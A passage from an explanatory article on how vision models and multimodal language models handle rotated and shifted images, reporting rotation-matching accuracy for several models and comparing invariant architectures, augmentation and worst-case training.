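The models did worse when asked whether rotating one picture could produce the other. GPT-5.2 was right for 99.5 percent of photographs but only 75.6 percent of handwritten characters from many scripts, where guessing would give 50 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right for 92.7 percent of photographs and 76.9 percent of characters. Qwen2.5-VL-7B nearly always answered "no" for the characters and recognised 2 percent of the true rotations.

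Qiu and colleagues looked for the cause in the visual encoder, which turns a picture into numbers for the model's language part. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the encoder's outputs for a character and its rotated copy stayed fairly similar even at large angles. The researchers conclude that the encoder keeps the information needed to match the two, and that the model loses this information when passing it to the language part.

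The evidence for this is limited. The comparison of encoder outputs covered only one of the six models, and similar outputs for rotated copies mean little unless different characters produce clearly different ones. The prompt also matters. With two worked examples, GPT-5.2 recognised 85.1 percent of true rotations of Malayalam letters, up from 34.0 percent without them, and its accuracy on unrelated pairs hardly fell. At least some of the necessary information must therefore reach the language part of that model.

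Judging whether one picture is a rotation of another also differs from classification, because it may require keeping track of the angle, which a classifier can ignore. Poor results on this task therefore don't show that a model would mislabel a rotated photograph.

### Combining the alternatives with worst-case training

The right method depends on the expected changes. For camera movements of a pixel or two, crop selection is enough for many uses and works with an already trained network. An alias-free design also handles fractions of a pixel, if the developer has the resources to train it. When objects can appear at any angle, equivariant filters or a standard pose are reasonable choices, though augmentation is simpler and did at least as well in Schmidt and Stober's tests. None of these designs handles snow, haze or a change in lighting. For those, and for combined shifts and rotations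 within a fixed range, training on altered pictures remains the more general method.

A developer can combine an invariant architecture with worst-case training, which influences which of the functions the architecture allows the network will learn. In Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, their rotation-equivariant network had the highest average accuracy after training on the worst of five angles, which supports the combination for rotations. Michaeli and Soudry didn't add worst-case training to their alias-free network, so its benefit there is unknown.

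In principle, a shift-invariant design would also make the search easier, because Engstrom and colleagues' grid of 775 combinations would shrink to its 31 angles. However, their shifts leave black strips at the edge instead of wrapping round, so an alias-free network would be only approximately invariant to them. The slowdowns from the two methods could also multiply, so worst-of-10 training of an alias-free network could take about 40 times as long as ordinary training.

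Large pretrained networks are easier to combine with further training, as Liu, Jiang and colleagues did for everyday image edits, because the stage that takes the most compute is already done. Crop selection can be added in front of the network after training, since it changes only which pixels the network receives.
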